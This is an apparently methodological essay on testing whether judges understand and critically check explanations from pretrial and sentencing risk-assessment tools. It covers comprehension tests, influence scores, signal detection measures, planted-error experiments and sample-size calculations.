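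### Why self-ratings are a poor substitute

Asking judges whether they understood an explanation is much quicker than testing them but unreliable, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They asked 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to predict whether a simulated AI would put a curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a heatmap highlighting that stretch, but in three of the four groups the researchers shifted the highlighting partly off target. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

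With a fully correct heatmap, participants predicted 69 per cent of the AI's decisions, and 59 per cent of them agreed that they understood how it worked. When the heatmap overlapped only 55 per cent of the right stretch, participants predicted 52.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, yet 37 per cent still agreed that they understood. Across the groups, no self-rating had an average correlation with prediction accuracy above 0.24. The relationship was somewhat stronger with fully correct explanations, but mainly among people who predicted well. Self-ratings were therefore least useful for detecting misunderstanding among people who predicted poorly, where a researcher would most want to detect it.

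The experiment also shows why one kind of objective question is not enough. In the group with the correct heatmap, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Of these, 12 named the pattern the AI used, nine named a wrong one and two named none. In the group with 85 per cent overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but nine of them correctly predicted fewer than 16 decisions. Abstract curves are harder to describe than a criminal record, so judges might show a smaller gap between predicting and explaining. A test should still ask them to predict the tool's output and to explain it in their own words.

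Self-ratings of understanding are useful alongside a test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) collected them before and after its objective questions. Doing the same with judges would show which of them had been confident but wrong, and whether answering the questions made them realize it, which matters because a judge who knows she is confused can ask for help.

### Listening to judges decide

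A written test can detect only the misreadings its author thought of. In a think-aloud study, participants explain their reasoning aloud while they decide, so researchers can hear mistakes nobody expected. They can also learn which parts of a report a judge skips, and whether she rejects an explanation because it confuses her or because she thinks it is irrelevant.

As with written reasons, what judges say aloud may not reflect what influenced the decision. Yacoby and colleagues note that judges may play down a tool's influence to protect their autonomy and professional status. The researcher's presence also changes the task. When judges in their study repeatedly skipped part of the report, the researchers asked why, which was reasonable but drew attention to that part. A think-aloud study therefore cannot show whether judges would read an explanation in a busy courtroom. Samples are also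 usually small, so these studies work best for finding misreadings that researchers can then count in a larger study.

Yacoby and colleagues recruited their eight judges through direct requests and referrals, first four from a Mountain state and later four from a Southwestern one. All worked in districts that already used the PSA, and they averaged 16.4 years of experience. The Zoom sessions lasted about an hour, and judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in that time.

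The researchers based the cases on 500 anonymised files from an Iowa county. They used only men charged with non-violent offences and invented the names, races and dates. For each defendant, they identified the changes to a single risk factor that would have altered the recommendation. One man had missed at least two hearings in the past two years, and the tool recommended a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. If he had missed only one, it would have recommended one phone call a month. If he had been 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older, it would have recommended electronic monitoring. The screen showed changes that led to milder recommendations on the left and changes that led to stricter ones on the right.

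After a tutorial and three comprehension questions, the judges started on the cases. They read each PSA report, thought aloud and chose a release option. Then they saw the counterfactual explanation and could change their decision.

The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One saw a version with a single missed hearing and thought the man now had only one. Others wanted to know what a hypothetical pending charge was for. Several got stuck because the changes on the left and right could not both be true. Some revised their decisions because they thought the changes were real.

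After the researchers corrected them, the judges disregarded the changes and kept their original decisions. One judge said they would be "more firmly convinced I was right". An explanation can leave a decision unchanged but make a judge more confident in it, so confidence is worth measuring separately.

In the first round, the researchers described the explanation without suggesting how to use it, because they didn't want to steer the judges. For the second round, they added a live presentation with examples. In one, a judge who thought a defendant's missed hearings should count for little could look up what the tool would have recommended if the defendant had missed fewer. The second group asked more questions and grasped the idea faster during training, but they behaved like the first group when they worked on the actual cases.

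One of the eight judges said that if a counterfactual explanation showed one small change moving the recommendation by several steps, they would wonder why the tool was so sensitive and might change their decision. The judge's first thought was that the original recommendation might be too lenient, so an explanation meant to encourage caution about the tool could also lead to stricter conditions. The judge also thought the explanation could be useful in a live hearing. For example, if old missed hearings had raised the recommendation but the defendant had since been through treatment, the judge could see how much difference discounting those missed hearings would make.

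### Why passing the quiz was not enough

During the second-round training, the researchers asked judges to explain the counterfactuals back to them. Yacoby and colleagues write in one place that nearly all the judges did this well, and in another that all four could. Yet when these judges reached the cases minutes later, they still mistook hypothetical changes for real ones.

The written quiz tested whether judges could find an entry on the screen. It could not have caught this mistake because its questions described each change as a "hypothetical situation", so judges were given the point they later misunderstood. Half the judges got one question wrong at first because they read the answer from the line above the correct one. All of them got it right on a second try, but the question was true-or-false, so only the right answer was left. Yacoby and colleagues consider the question tricky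 and do not take the error as a sign of deeper confusion, which is probably right.

A researcher testing comprehension in use has to check it during a decision, without hinting at the answer. She could ask judges to summarise the defendant's record in two sentences straight after they decide. If a summary of the warehouse thief's record mentions only one earlier conviction, the judge has mistaken the counterfactual for a fact.

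The judges' decisions can provide a second check. The researcher could randomly show some judges a change that leads to a milder recommendation and others a change that leads to a stricter one. Judges who think the changes are real should become more lenient in the first group and harsher in the second. Judges who understand the explanation but conclude that the case is close to a cutoff could show the same pattern, so the researcher would need the summaries to tell the two kinds of judges apart.

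### Legal training or a confusing screen?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the trouble. Law students learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. A counterfactual explanation instead shows how the tool works by altering a record that the defendant can no longer change.

This is plausible, but one of their own examples counts against it. In employment discrimination cases, courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee's race or gender had been different. This tests the manager's decision by changing a fact about the employee, much as a counterfactual explanation tests a tool's decision by changing a fact about the defendant. Judges therefore know this form of reasoning, but they may not have realised that they were meant to examine the tool.

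The wording and layout of the screen could also have caused the misreading. A risk factor "changes from Yes → No", and the arrow and present tense make this look like an update to a file. The screen did include the word "hypothetically", and its question was about the original defendant. But judges also had to decide again in light of additional information, which they could reasonably assume was about the case.

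Judges still ignored the changes after the researchers had corrected them. The fact that they had already decided is a simpler and better explanation than the design of the screen. Several also said they gave the PSA's scores little weight, and someone who has barely used a recommendation has little reason to care how it might have been different. The lack of benefit isn't limited to people with legal training. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, lay participants predicted no better with counterfactual explanations than with the score alone.

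The small sample weakens some findings more than others. Yacoby and colleagues report that all eight judges misread the changes. If only half of all judges were prone to this, the probability of all eight doing it would be 1 in 256, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the judges were not a random sample. The evidence that better training doesn't help is much weaker. If the second-round training led one judge in three to use the explanations, a group of four would still include no judge who used them about one time in five. The two groups also came from different states, which makes them harder to compare.

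An experiment could test whether legal training or screen design causes more of the misreading by giving the same cases to judges and laypeople. Half of each group would see the original screen, and half would see a plainer version: "This man missed two hearings. If he had missed one, the tool would have recommended a monthly phone call." If legal training is the main cause, judges should misread both versions more often than laypeople do. If the screen is the main cause, both groups should misread the plainer version less often.

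Yacoby and colleagues also suggest letting judges ask the tool their own what-if questions. A judge who chose the hypothetical change herself would be much less likely to mistake it for a fact about the defendant.

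## Telling engagement from deference

A judge who passes every comprehension question can still follow a recommendation without comparing it with the case. Suppose the tool recommends custody for the warehouse thief and she imposes it. She could have reached that sentence in three ways. She may have checked the score against his record and found it sound, which is engagement. She may have copied the recommendation without asking whether it was right for him, which is deference. Or she may have decided on custody from the file before she saw the score.

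In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how someone could prove in court that a person relied too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. They conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough evidence. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many cases, but some of the most common measures cannot distinguish careful judges from careless ones.

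### Three judges, one tool

Suppose a tool recommends either custody or probation in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them, by a standard the researchers set beforehand. Because there are only two options, a judge who overrides a wrong recommendation always reaches the right decision.

Judge A follows all 100 of a tool's recommendations, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Judge B follows 63 of the correct ones and overrides 21 of the wrong ones. Judge C follows 72 per cent of the recommendations, chosen at random, so on average she gets 0.72 × 70 + 0.28 × 30 = 58.8 cases right.

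| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 70 | 84 | about 59 |
| Follow rate when the tool is right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Follow rate when the tool is wrong | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Difference between the two follow rates | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Judges B and C agree with the tool equally often, although B corrects most of its mistakes and C does worse than the tool would alone. What separates them is the difference between their follow rates for correct and wrong recommendations, which is zero for C but not for B. The difference is also zero for A, because she never overrides the tool. She gets more cases right than C only because the tool is usually right.

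Agreement is still a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Eight of these also reported how often people agreed with the AI. The review left out several other studies because they measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched their answers, none of which shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

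### Asking for a decision before the advice

A fourth judge could match Judge B's figures without looking at the tool, by reaching the same decisions alone. Researchers can rule this out by asking for a decision before they show the recommendation and again afterwards, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

Suppose Judge B reaches her own decision in each case before she sees the tool's. In the 70 cases where the tool is right, she has already made the same decision in 56, and she changes her mind in seven of the other 14. In the 30 cases where the tool is wrong, she has made the same mistake in nine and keeps her own correct decision in the other 21. Her final figures match those in the table, but the tool changed only seven of her decisions, which raised her number of correct decisions from 77 to 84.

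*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. For Judge B this is 7 / 35, or 0.2. The other 65 cases can't be used to measure her reliance because she and the tool already agreed.

Researchers can then divide the disagreements by who was right, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does. Relative AI reliance is the share of a judge's mistakes that she corrects when the tool is right, here 7 / 14 = 0.5. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct decisions that she keeps when the tool is wrong, here 21 / 21 = 1. An explanation that helps judges check the advice should raise one of these figures without lowering the other.

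Recording a first decision can change the second, because people like to stay consistent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that this tendency is particularly strong under pressure, and it models a judge's responsiveness to a tool as partly dependent on the experiment's design. A judge who has just entered "probation" may reject good advice that she would have taken if she had seen it first. In court, the score usually arrives with the pre-sentence report, before the judge has decided anything. To keep that order, researchers need a separate group that decides without the tool, for comparison.

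### The influence score

With such a group, researchers can calculate an influence score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, introduced it in an online experiment in which 554 laypeople predicted pretrial risk, and Ibrahim and colleagues later adopted it:

$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

Here p is a person's estimate after seeing the tool's prediction, r is that prediction, and b is the average estimate of people who did not see it. Suppose judges without the tool put the warehouse thief's risk at 40 per cent on average, the tool predicts 60, and a judge who has seen that prediction estimates 55. Her influence score is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so her estimate is three quarters of the way from the unaided average to the tool's prediction. A score of 0 means no movement towards the prediction, and 1 means complete adoption. An estimate of 65, which is past the tool's figure,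 would give 1.25.

The score becomes unstable when the tool's figure is close to the unaided average. If the tool said 60 per cent and judges without it averaged 58 per cent, an answer of 55 would score −1.5 and an answer of 65 would score 3.5, although both are five points from the tool's figure. Both studies therefore excluded cases where the gap was smaller than five percentage points, which removed 112 of 500 defendants in Green and Chen's experiment. As a result, the score cannot be used to tell whether people check advice that they expected anyway.

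The baseline is also an average of other people's answers. A strict judge who would have said 55 per cent without help scores 0.75 even if she never looked at the tool. Random assignment evens out such differences across a large group, so the score is better for comparing arms than for grading individual judges.

Even an accurate influence score doesn't show why a judge's estimate moved. One judge may reach 55 per cent because the tool's figure made her look again at the revoked probation, another because he split the difference between his estimate and the tool's, and a third because she anchored on the tool's number without noticing. Asking people helps a little, since participants in Green and Chen's experiment could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them. But a judge who knows that the tool changed her estimate may still not know whether she had a good reason to change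 it.

### Planting errors

Comparing how often judges follow a tool when it is right and when it is wrong is unfair to them if real outcomes determine whether the tool was right. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 similar defendants a 70 per cent chance of committing a new felony, and 70 of them commit one. The tool was "wrong" about the other 30, but perhaps nobody could have picked them out from their files. A judge who follows the tool in all 100 cases may have checked every one carefully.

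Researchers can avoid this by planting errors in the advice and making sure that a careful judge could find them. For the test to be fair, the judge's materials must contain everything she needs to find the error, and correcting it must change the recommendation. She must also have time to look and permission to override the tool, and she must have been told that it can be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, badly presented information and too little time among the things that stop people noticing signs of an error. If the only clue is on page 40 of a file and the judge has four minutes, the experiment mostly tests how fast she reads.

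In a pilot study, researchers can check how hard the error is to find by asking a few experienced judges to look for it with no time limit. If most of them miss it, the error is too obscure, and if they all see it at a glance, it is too obvious for an explanation to help.

Nobody knows the right sentence for the warehouse thief, but a researcher can still plant an error in the facts the tool used, or in how it used them.

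| Error | How to plant it in the warehouse thief's case | What an explanation could show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The court record lists one earlier felony conviction, but the tool counted two. | A feature attribution prints "Two earlier felony convictions: +4". |
| Omitted fact | A letter shows that he broke his probation by missing appointments while in hospital. The tool adds three points for any revocation. | A feature attribution shows the three points but not the hospital stay. |
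| Double counting | The local guideline already raises the sentencing range for his earlier convictions. The tool recommends going above that range because of the same convictions. | A written rationale states the reason openly. |

The wrong input is the easiest to defend, since judges who disagree about the sentence can still agree on whether a defendant has one conviction or two. Judges may disagree about whether the omitted fact, the hospital stay, excuses the missed appointments, so a panel of lawyers should agree beforehand that a careful judge would at least address it.

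Double counting needs the most care. Giving points for both a conviction and a revocation that came from the same event is not necessarily a mistake, because the tool's designers may have allowed for the overlap when they set the points. Counting the same convictions twice when setting the length of a sentence is a clearer error where local law forbids it.

An explanation may reveal one kind of error and hide another, so a study should include several kinds of error. The explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right, and Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers now study this situation. A judge who checks the case should then keep the recommendation and disregard the explanation's error.

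To see whether judges respond to an error, researchers can show the same recommendation with two versions of the record. These are invented results for the wrong input, with a tool that recommends custody every time:

| Share of judges choosing custody | Record lists two convictions (tool's input correct) | Record lists one conviction (tool's input wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 45% |
| Recommendation alone | 75% | 65% |
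| Recommendation and feature attribution | 75% | 45% |

The first row is necessary because a shorter record makes judges more lenient even without a tool. With the recommendation alone, the mistaken advice raises the custody rate from 45 to 65 per cent. With the feature attribution, judges still give weight to sound advice, but on the flawed case they choose custody exactly as often as judges without the tool, as we would expect if they noticed the error and discarded the advice.

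A judge who finds one error will probably look harder for others, so a session full of errors would make her more alert than she is in court. Researchers can plant only a few errors, place them at random and analyse each judge's response to her first error separately. But with three errors per judge, someone who follows 72 per cent of recommendations at random, like Judge C, would override at least two of the errors about one time in five. The results therefore describe groups of judges better than individuals.

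Planting errors means misleading the participants, so researchers have a duty to debrief them afterwards. They should tell each judge which cases contained errors, where the evidence of those errors was and why the study needed them. This is especially important if the judge uses the real tool at work, because she might otherwise leave with a false idea of how often it fails. She should also be able to withdraw her data, and the researchers should not keep a record linking her name to the errors she missed. They should never plant an error in a live case, where a real defendant could go to prison because of it.

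### Reading times, clicks, questions and reasons

Researchers can use planted errors only in simulated cases. They can also record what judges do before they decide, sometimes in working courts, but a judge who is deferring to the tool can do the same things.

Reading time is the easiest measure to collect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Very short times are informative, since four seconds is too short to read a 300-word explanation. Long times are much less informative, because a deferring judge may leave the page open during a phone call, or read every line and then copy the recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation, and the two groups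 did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Software can also log whether a judge opens the explanation. If she never does, it cannot have helped her, although she may still have checked the recommendation against the file. A judge who defers to the tool might still open the explanation out of habit, because the software requires it, or to find wording for her reasons after she has decided. The log should therefore record whether she opened it before or after deciding. She is more likely to be engaging with the explanation if she opens it more often when something in the file conflicts with the recommendation, because a habit would not vary like this.

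Judges' questions are more revealing, but their content matters more than their number. A judge who asks "Is that a high score?" may only want reassurance before following it. Judges might also ask about the tool in open court so that the defendant feels heard. A judge who asks "Why does it count two convictions when the record lists one?" has almost certainly checked the tool's count against the record. A judge who asks nothing may still be engaged, particularly if the defence lawyer has already raised the problem.

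A judge who defers to the tool can copy her written reasons from its explanation, for example by writing that custody is appropriate "given his age, his earlier convictions and his revoked probation". Her reasons would be better evidence of engagement if they included a relevant fact that the explanation left out, such as a hospital stay, or a serious argument against the sentence she chose.

In a simulated study, researchers can check these measures against planted errors. If judges who read for longer catch no more errors than the others, reading time is a poor measure of engagement in that setting.

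### Overriding without checking

An override shows that the judge did not simply follow the tool, but it does not show that she checked the advice. Judge C overrides 28 recommendations without thinking about any of them. A judge might also override the tool because she distrusts algorithms in general or never imprisons anyone for theft. An engaged judge will often follow the tool because she has checked the recommendation and found nothing wrong with it.

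Participants in Green and Chen's experiment who saw the tool's prediction chose a different figure 59 per cent of the time. Their predictions scored 0.786 on average and the tool's scored 0.807 (higher is better), so their changes tended to make the predictions worse. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the tool completely had the highest average score, 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it had the lowest, 0.77. These two groups are tiny, and the task rewarded only accurate prediction, but their scores fit this pattern.

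Some people who departed from the tool's prediction had evidently read the defendant's profile. They were more likely to go above it when the defendant had more earlier arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted. Green and Chen describe this as essentially double-counting. A feature attribution might help, because a judge who sees that earlier convictions have already added four points has less reason to add more.

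The AI Act's wording could encourage overriding for its own sake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act identifies over-reliance as a danger but not under-reliance, and that measures against over-reliance could lead people to discount good advice. If a court treated a high override rate as proof of human oversight, judges could meet that standard by overriding the tool at random.

### Discernment and readiness to follow

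An explanation can make a judge better at telling good advice from bad, or it can make her more willing to follow any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present among noise, as when a radar operator has to tell aircraft from interference. Two operators may be equally good at this even if one reports every flicker, catching all the aircraft but raising many false alarms, while the other reports only the brightest flickers, raising few false alarms but missing some aircraft.

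Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to people who receive advice. They treat correct advice as the signal, so the hit rate H is how often a person follows correct advice, and the false alarm rate F is how often she follows wrong advice.

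The theory assumes that every recommendation strikes the judge as more or less convincing. Correct ones are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each forms a bell curve with the same spread. The judge follows any recommendation that is convincing enough to pass her threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Z(0.5) = 0, Z(0.9) = 1.28 and Z(0.3) = −0.52. The first number, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures discernment. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. A negative c means the judge is generally inclined to follow the tool.

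Judge B has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.3, so her d′ is about 1.8 and her c is −0.38. Judge C has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.58. Judge A's rates are both 1, for which Z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust such extreme rates slightly before using the formulas.

The difference between a judge's follow rates for correct and wrong recommendations reflects both discernment and readiness to follow. A judge who follows 98 per cent of correct recommendations and 60 per cent of wrong ones has a difference of 0.38, compared with Judge B's 0.6, but both have a d′ of 1.8. She can tell good advice from bad as well as Judge B can, but needs less convincing to follow it.

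Suppose judges who see only the recommendation follow 80 per cent of correct advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice, while judges who also see an explanation follow 90 and 76 per cent. With a tool that is right 70 times in 100, correct decisions rise from 68 to about 70, even though judges who see the explanation are no better at telling correct advice from wrong (d′ is 0.59 without the explanation and 0.58 with it). They are more willing to follow advice of either kind (c falls from −0.55 to −0.99), and because the tool is usually right, this alone produces the extra correct decisions. Telling judges to trust the tool more could have had the same effect.

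Berger and colleagues applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their minds. Sixteen experimental conditions, none involving criminal justice, added explanations or similar help, but there was no clear overall pattern of people judging the advice better or following it more readily.

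Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little from explanations. A perfectly rational person who has the case file and the recommendation, and correctly understands how the two relate to the outcome, learns nothing from an explanation because it only restates information she already has. Real judges have limited attention and often don't know how the tool works. An explanation can help them by pointing out something they would have missed, such as a second conviction that the tool counted but that isn't in the record.

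### The same accuracy with a different threshold

Benk and Miller tested whether the design of an AI system can change people's thresholds without changing their accuracy. They recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom and kept 290 after exclusions. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and decided whether a given theme was present. They did ten of these puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers prepared the AI's answers with GPT-4, and 70 per cent of the answers were right.

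One group had no AI. A second received only a recommendation, a third received one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth received one with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The signal in this study was the presence of the theme, not the correctness of the advice, so a low threshold meant that people needed less evidence to say the theme was there.

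Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups with recommendations had lower thresholds than the group without AI. The differences were 0.19 for the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the tool for exploring alternatives. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. People who knew more about the task had better discernment, but their thresholds were no different.

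At sentencing, a shift in the type of mistakes judges make could change who goes to prison. Suppose that in 100 cases, judges wrongly treat 10 people as high risk and 20 as low risk. If using a tool reversed those figures, accuracy would be unchanged, but judges would wrongly treat twice as many people as high risk.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which may be too strong. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so they were very reluctant to say a theme was present. The recommendations moved people towards neutral, and even the largest shift left them well on the cautious side. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but that does not prove it was equal, particularly with so few puzzles per person. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and the "experts" among them knew more about such puzzles. A study of judges could look for the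 same effect by reporting the two kinds of mistake separately, along with how strict the judges were without the tool.

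## Designing the comparison and calculating the sample size

A full design randomly assigns judges to four groups that all read the same case files. One group gets only the files, which the researcher needs in order to measure how strict judges are without the tool. The other three also get the tool's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with filler text that is as long as the explanation but carries no information about how the tool reached its output. The researcher can then measure what the explanation adds by comparing the group that gets it with the two that get the recommendation without it.

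In this invented example, a panel has agreed beforehand on the correct decision in each case. Judges make that decision 50 per cent of the time with the file only, 58 per cent with the recommendation alone, 61 per cent with the filler and 62 per cent with the explanation.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone and file only | Does the advice improve decisions? | 8 points |
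| Explanation and recommendation alone | Does adding the explanation improve them further? | 4 points |
| Filler and recommendation alone | Would any extra text do the same? | 3 points |
| Explanation and filler | Does the content of the explanation matter? | 1 point |
| Explanation and file only | Does the whole package help? | 12 points |

Of the 12-point difference between "no tool" and "explained tool", eight points come from the recommendation, three from having something more to read, and one from the explanation's content. A researcher who compared only those two conditions might credit the explanation with all 12.

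Green and Chen avoided this mistake in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked 1,156 online workers in the United States to predict whether pretrial defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a score and a list of the facts that raised or lowered it predicted better than those who saw only the defendant's profile, but not significantly better than those who saw the score alone. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no significant improvement over the score alone. Neither experiment had an arm with filler text.

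### Writing the filler

For the warehouse thief, the filler could read: "The tool compared this defendant's record with the records of earlier defendants. It combined the results into a score and matched the score to a recommendation." This is true of every case, so it doesn't explain the recommendation in any particular one. The filler should not add that the tool can be wrong, because such a warning may change decisions by itself.

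Psychologists call such text placebic. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested it on 189 online participants, who chose the best age for fictional people to start claiming a US state pension. In ten practice rounds, a third of the participants got real explanations after each answer, a third got placebic ones and a third got none. They all then did ten more rounds without help. Participants who had read real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

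The filler group also made the largest errors on average, although its difference from the group with no explanations could easily be due to chance. If filler distracts people, comparing an explanation with filler will overstate the explanation's benefit. The arm that sees only the recommendation guards against this.

Each arm should also differ from the next in only one respect. If a written rationale gives the tool's error rate, judges in the arms without a rationale need that rate too. Otherwise, the researcher cannot tell whether the prose or the error rate caused any difference between the arms.

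### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

If a judge records a decision before seeing the advice, that decision serves as her baseline, but she may then stick to it. Evidence on the size of this risk comes from quite different groups of people.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked laypeople to predict rearrest among people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Berger and colleagues, who reused the data, counted 531 participants. Some participants saw the tool's estimate at once, while others answered first, then saw it and could revise. The two groups were almost equally accurate, but those who answered first ended up closer to the tool's estimate. Perhaps they took the second chance to answer as a prompt to revise. Guo and colleagues question how similar the two groups were, because a perfectly rational participant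 could have expected a different score in each.

Professionals behaved differently in a small experiment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises similar findings that deciding first reduces reliance on mistaken advice but also makes experts less likely to use advice more accurate than their own judgement. Judges are probably more like the radiologists than like online workers, because they too have settled ways of deciding.

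A first decision may not be a clean baseline either. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who never saw the tool had an average prediction score of 0.750, where 1 is perfect. Participants who answered before and after seeing the tool's prediction in each case averaged 0.772 on their first answers and 0.782 on their final ones. Their final answers were 0.010 better than their first answers, but 0.032 better than the answers of people who never saw the tool. Green and Chen attribute the higher first scores to participants having learned from the tool's predictions in earlier cases.

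For a test of explanations, showing judges everything at once is the better default, because it is closer to court practice and the file-only arm already provides a baseline for the group. A researcher who also wants a baseline for each judge can have everyone decide a few cases without the tool at the start of the session, before they have learned anything from it. Deciding these separate cases doesn't commit the judges to an answer in the later ones.

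### What goes into the case file

The choice of case materials can determine whether a tool looks useful. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that laypeople predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS (62 per cent correct versus 65 per cent). Their participants read short descriptions listing five risk factors and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. Its 645 online participants each made 50 predictions, with or without feedback. When nearly half the defendants had been rearrested, participants with feedback were right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent, much as in the original experiment. When the task was to predict rearrest for a violent crime, which had happened to only 11 per cent of defendants, COMPAS was right 89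 per cent of the time, the same score as answering "no" every time. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

In two of their four datasets, Lin and colleagues also varied the length of the descriptions. Some participants saw only a few basic facts, while others saw around ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts hardly changed how well people predicted, but statistical models made better use of them. When participants read the longer descriptions of people on probation, the half they considered riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74 per cent for the half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, an established instrument. A researcher who used only short descriptions would have underestimated how much the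 tool could help.

An experiment on explanations has a further reason to use fuller files, because a judge who sees only the facts that the tool used cannot notice that it left something out, such as the thief's stay in hospital. Lin and colleagues included only facts relevant to risk in their longer descriptions, and they ask future researchers to add the kind of irrelevant and distracting facts found in real files. Fogliato and colleagues point out that prediction studies deliberately omit a defendant's culpability and necessarily omit the lawyers' arguments. In their analysis, real sentencing decisions appeared to depend on the gravity of the crime as well as on the risk of rearrest. A sentencing vignette therefore needs the facts of the offence, any mitigation and what each side asked for.

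Experiments should usually leave out feedback on outcomes, because judges rarely get it and it can distort the results. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants with feedback scored 0.751, against 0.774 for those who saw only the tool's score. Many of those with feedback had moved their predictions towards 0 or 100 per cent after seeing that every outcome was a yes or a no, and the Brier score penalises that heavily. Lin and colleagues' measure of accuracy would not penalise this shift, because it considered only whether a prediction was above or below 50 per cent.

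The researcher must also choose which cases to include. A case cannot reveal an effect if every judge would imprison the defendant whatever the tool recommended. The radiology experiment deliberately included many X-rays on which experts had disagreed. This makes effects easier to detect, but the results then apply to hard cases rather than an ordinary caseload. It also helps to draw each judge's cases from a large pool, as Green and Chen did with 40 profiles from a set of 300. If all the judges read the same ten cases, any effect may be specific to those cases, and recruiting more judges will not show whether it is.

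### How many judges

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 50 per cent with the recommendation alone to 60 per cent with the explanation. She uses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so if the explanation does nothing, she has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly announcing an effect in either direction. She also wants 80 per cent power, meaning that if the rise is real, she has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of decisions she needs in each arm is

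$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 384.2$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the power.

About 384 decisions per arm would be enough if each came from a different judge. But a strict judge tends to be strict in every case, so her tenth decision adds less information than her first. The within-judge correlation, ρ, measures this similarity from 0 for unrelated decisions to 1 for identical ones. If each judge decides m cases, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten cases per judge and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each arm then needs 384.2 × 2.8, or about 1,076 decisions, which means 108 judges per arm and 432 in all four.

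Giving each judge more cases only slightly reduces the number of judges needed. The study needs 93 judges per arm with 20 cases each, 85 with 40, and at least 77 however many cases each judge decides. The effect size and the assumed correlation between decisions by the same judge matter far more. The researcher can estimate that correlation from a pilot study or from earlier experiments with judges.

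| Judges needed per arm, at ten cases each | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect a rise from 50% to 70% | 18 | 26 | 34 |
| To detect a rise from 50% to 60% | 73 | 108 | 143 |
| To detect a rise from 50% to 55% | 297 | 437 | 578 |

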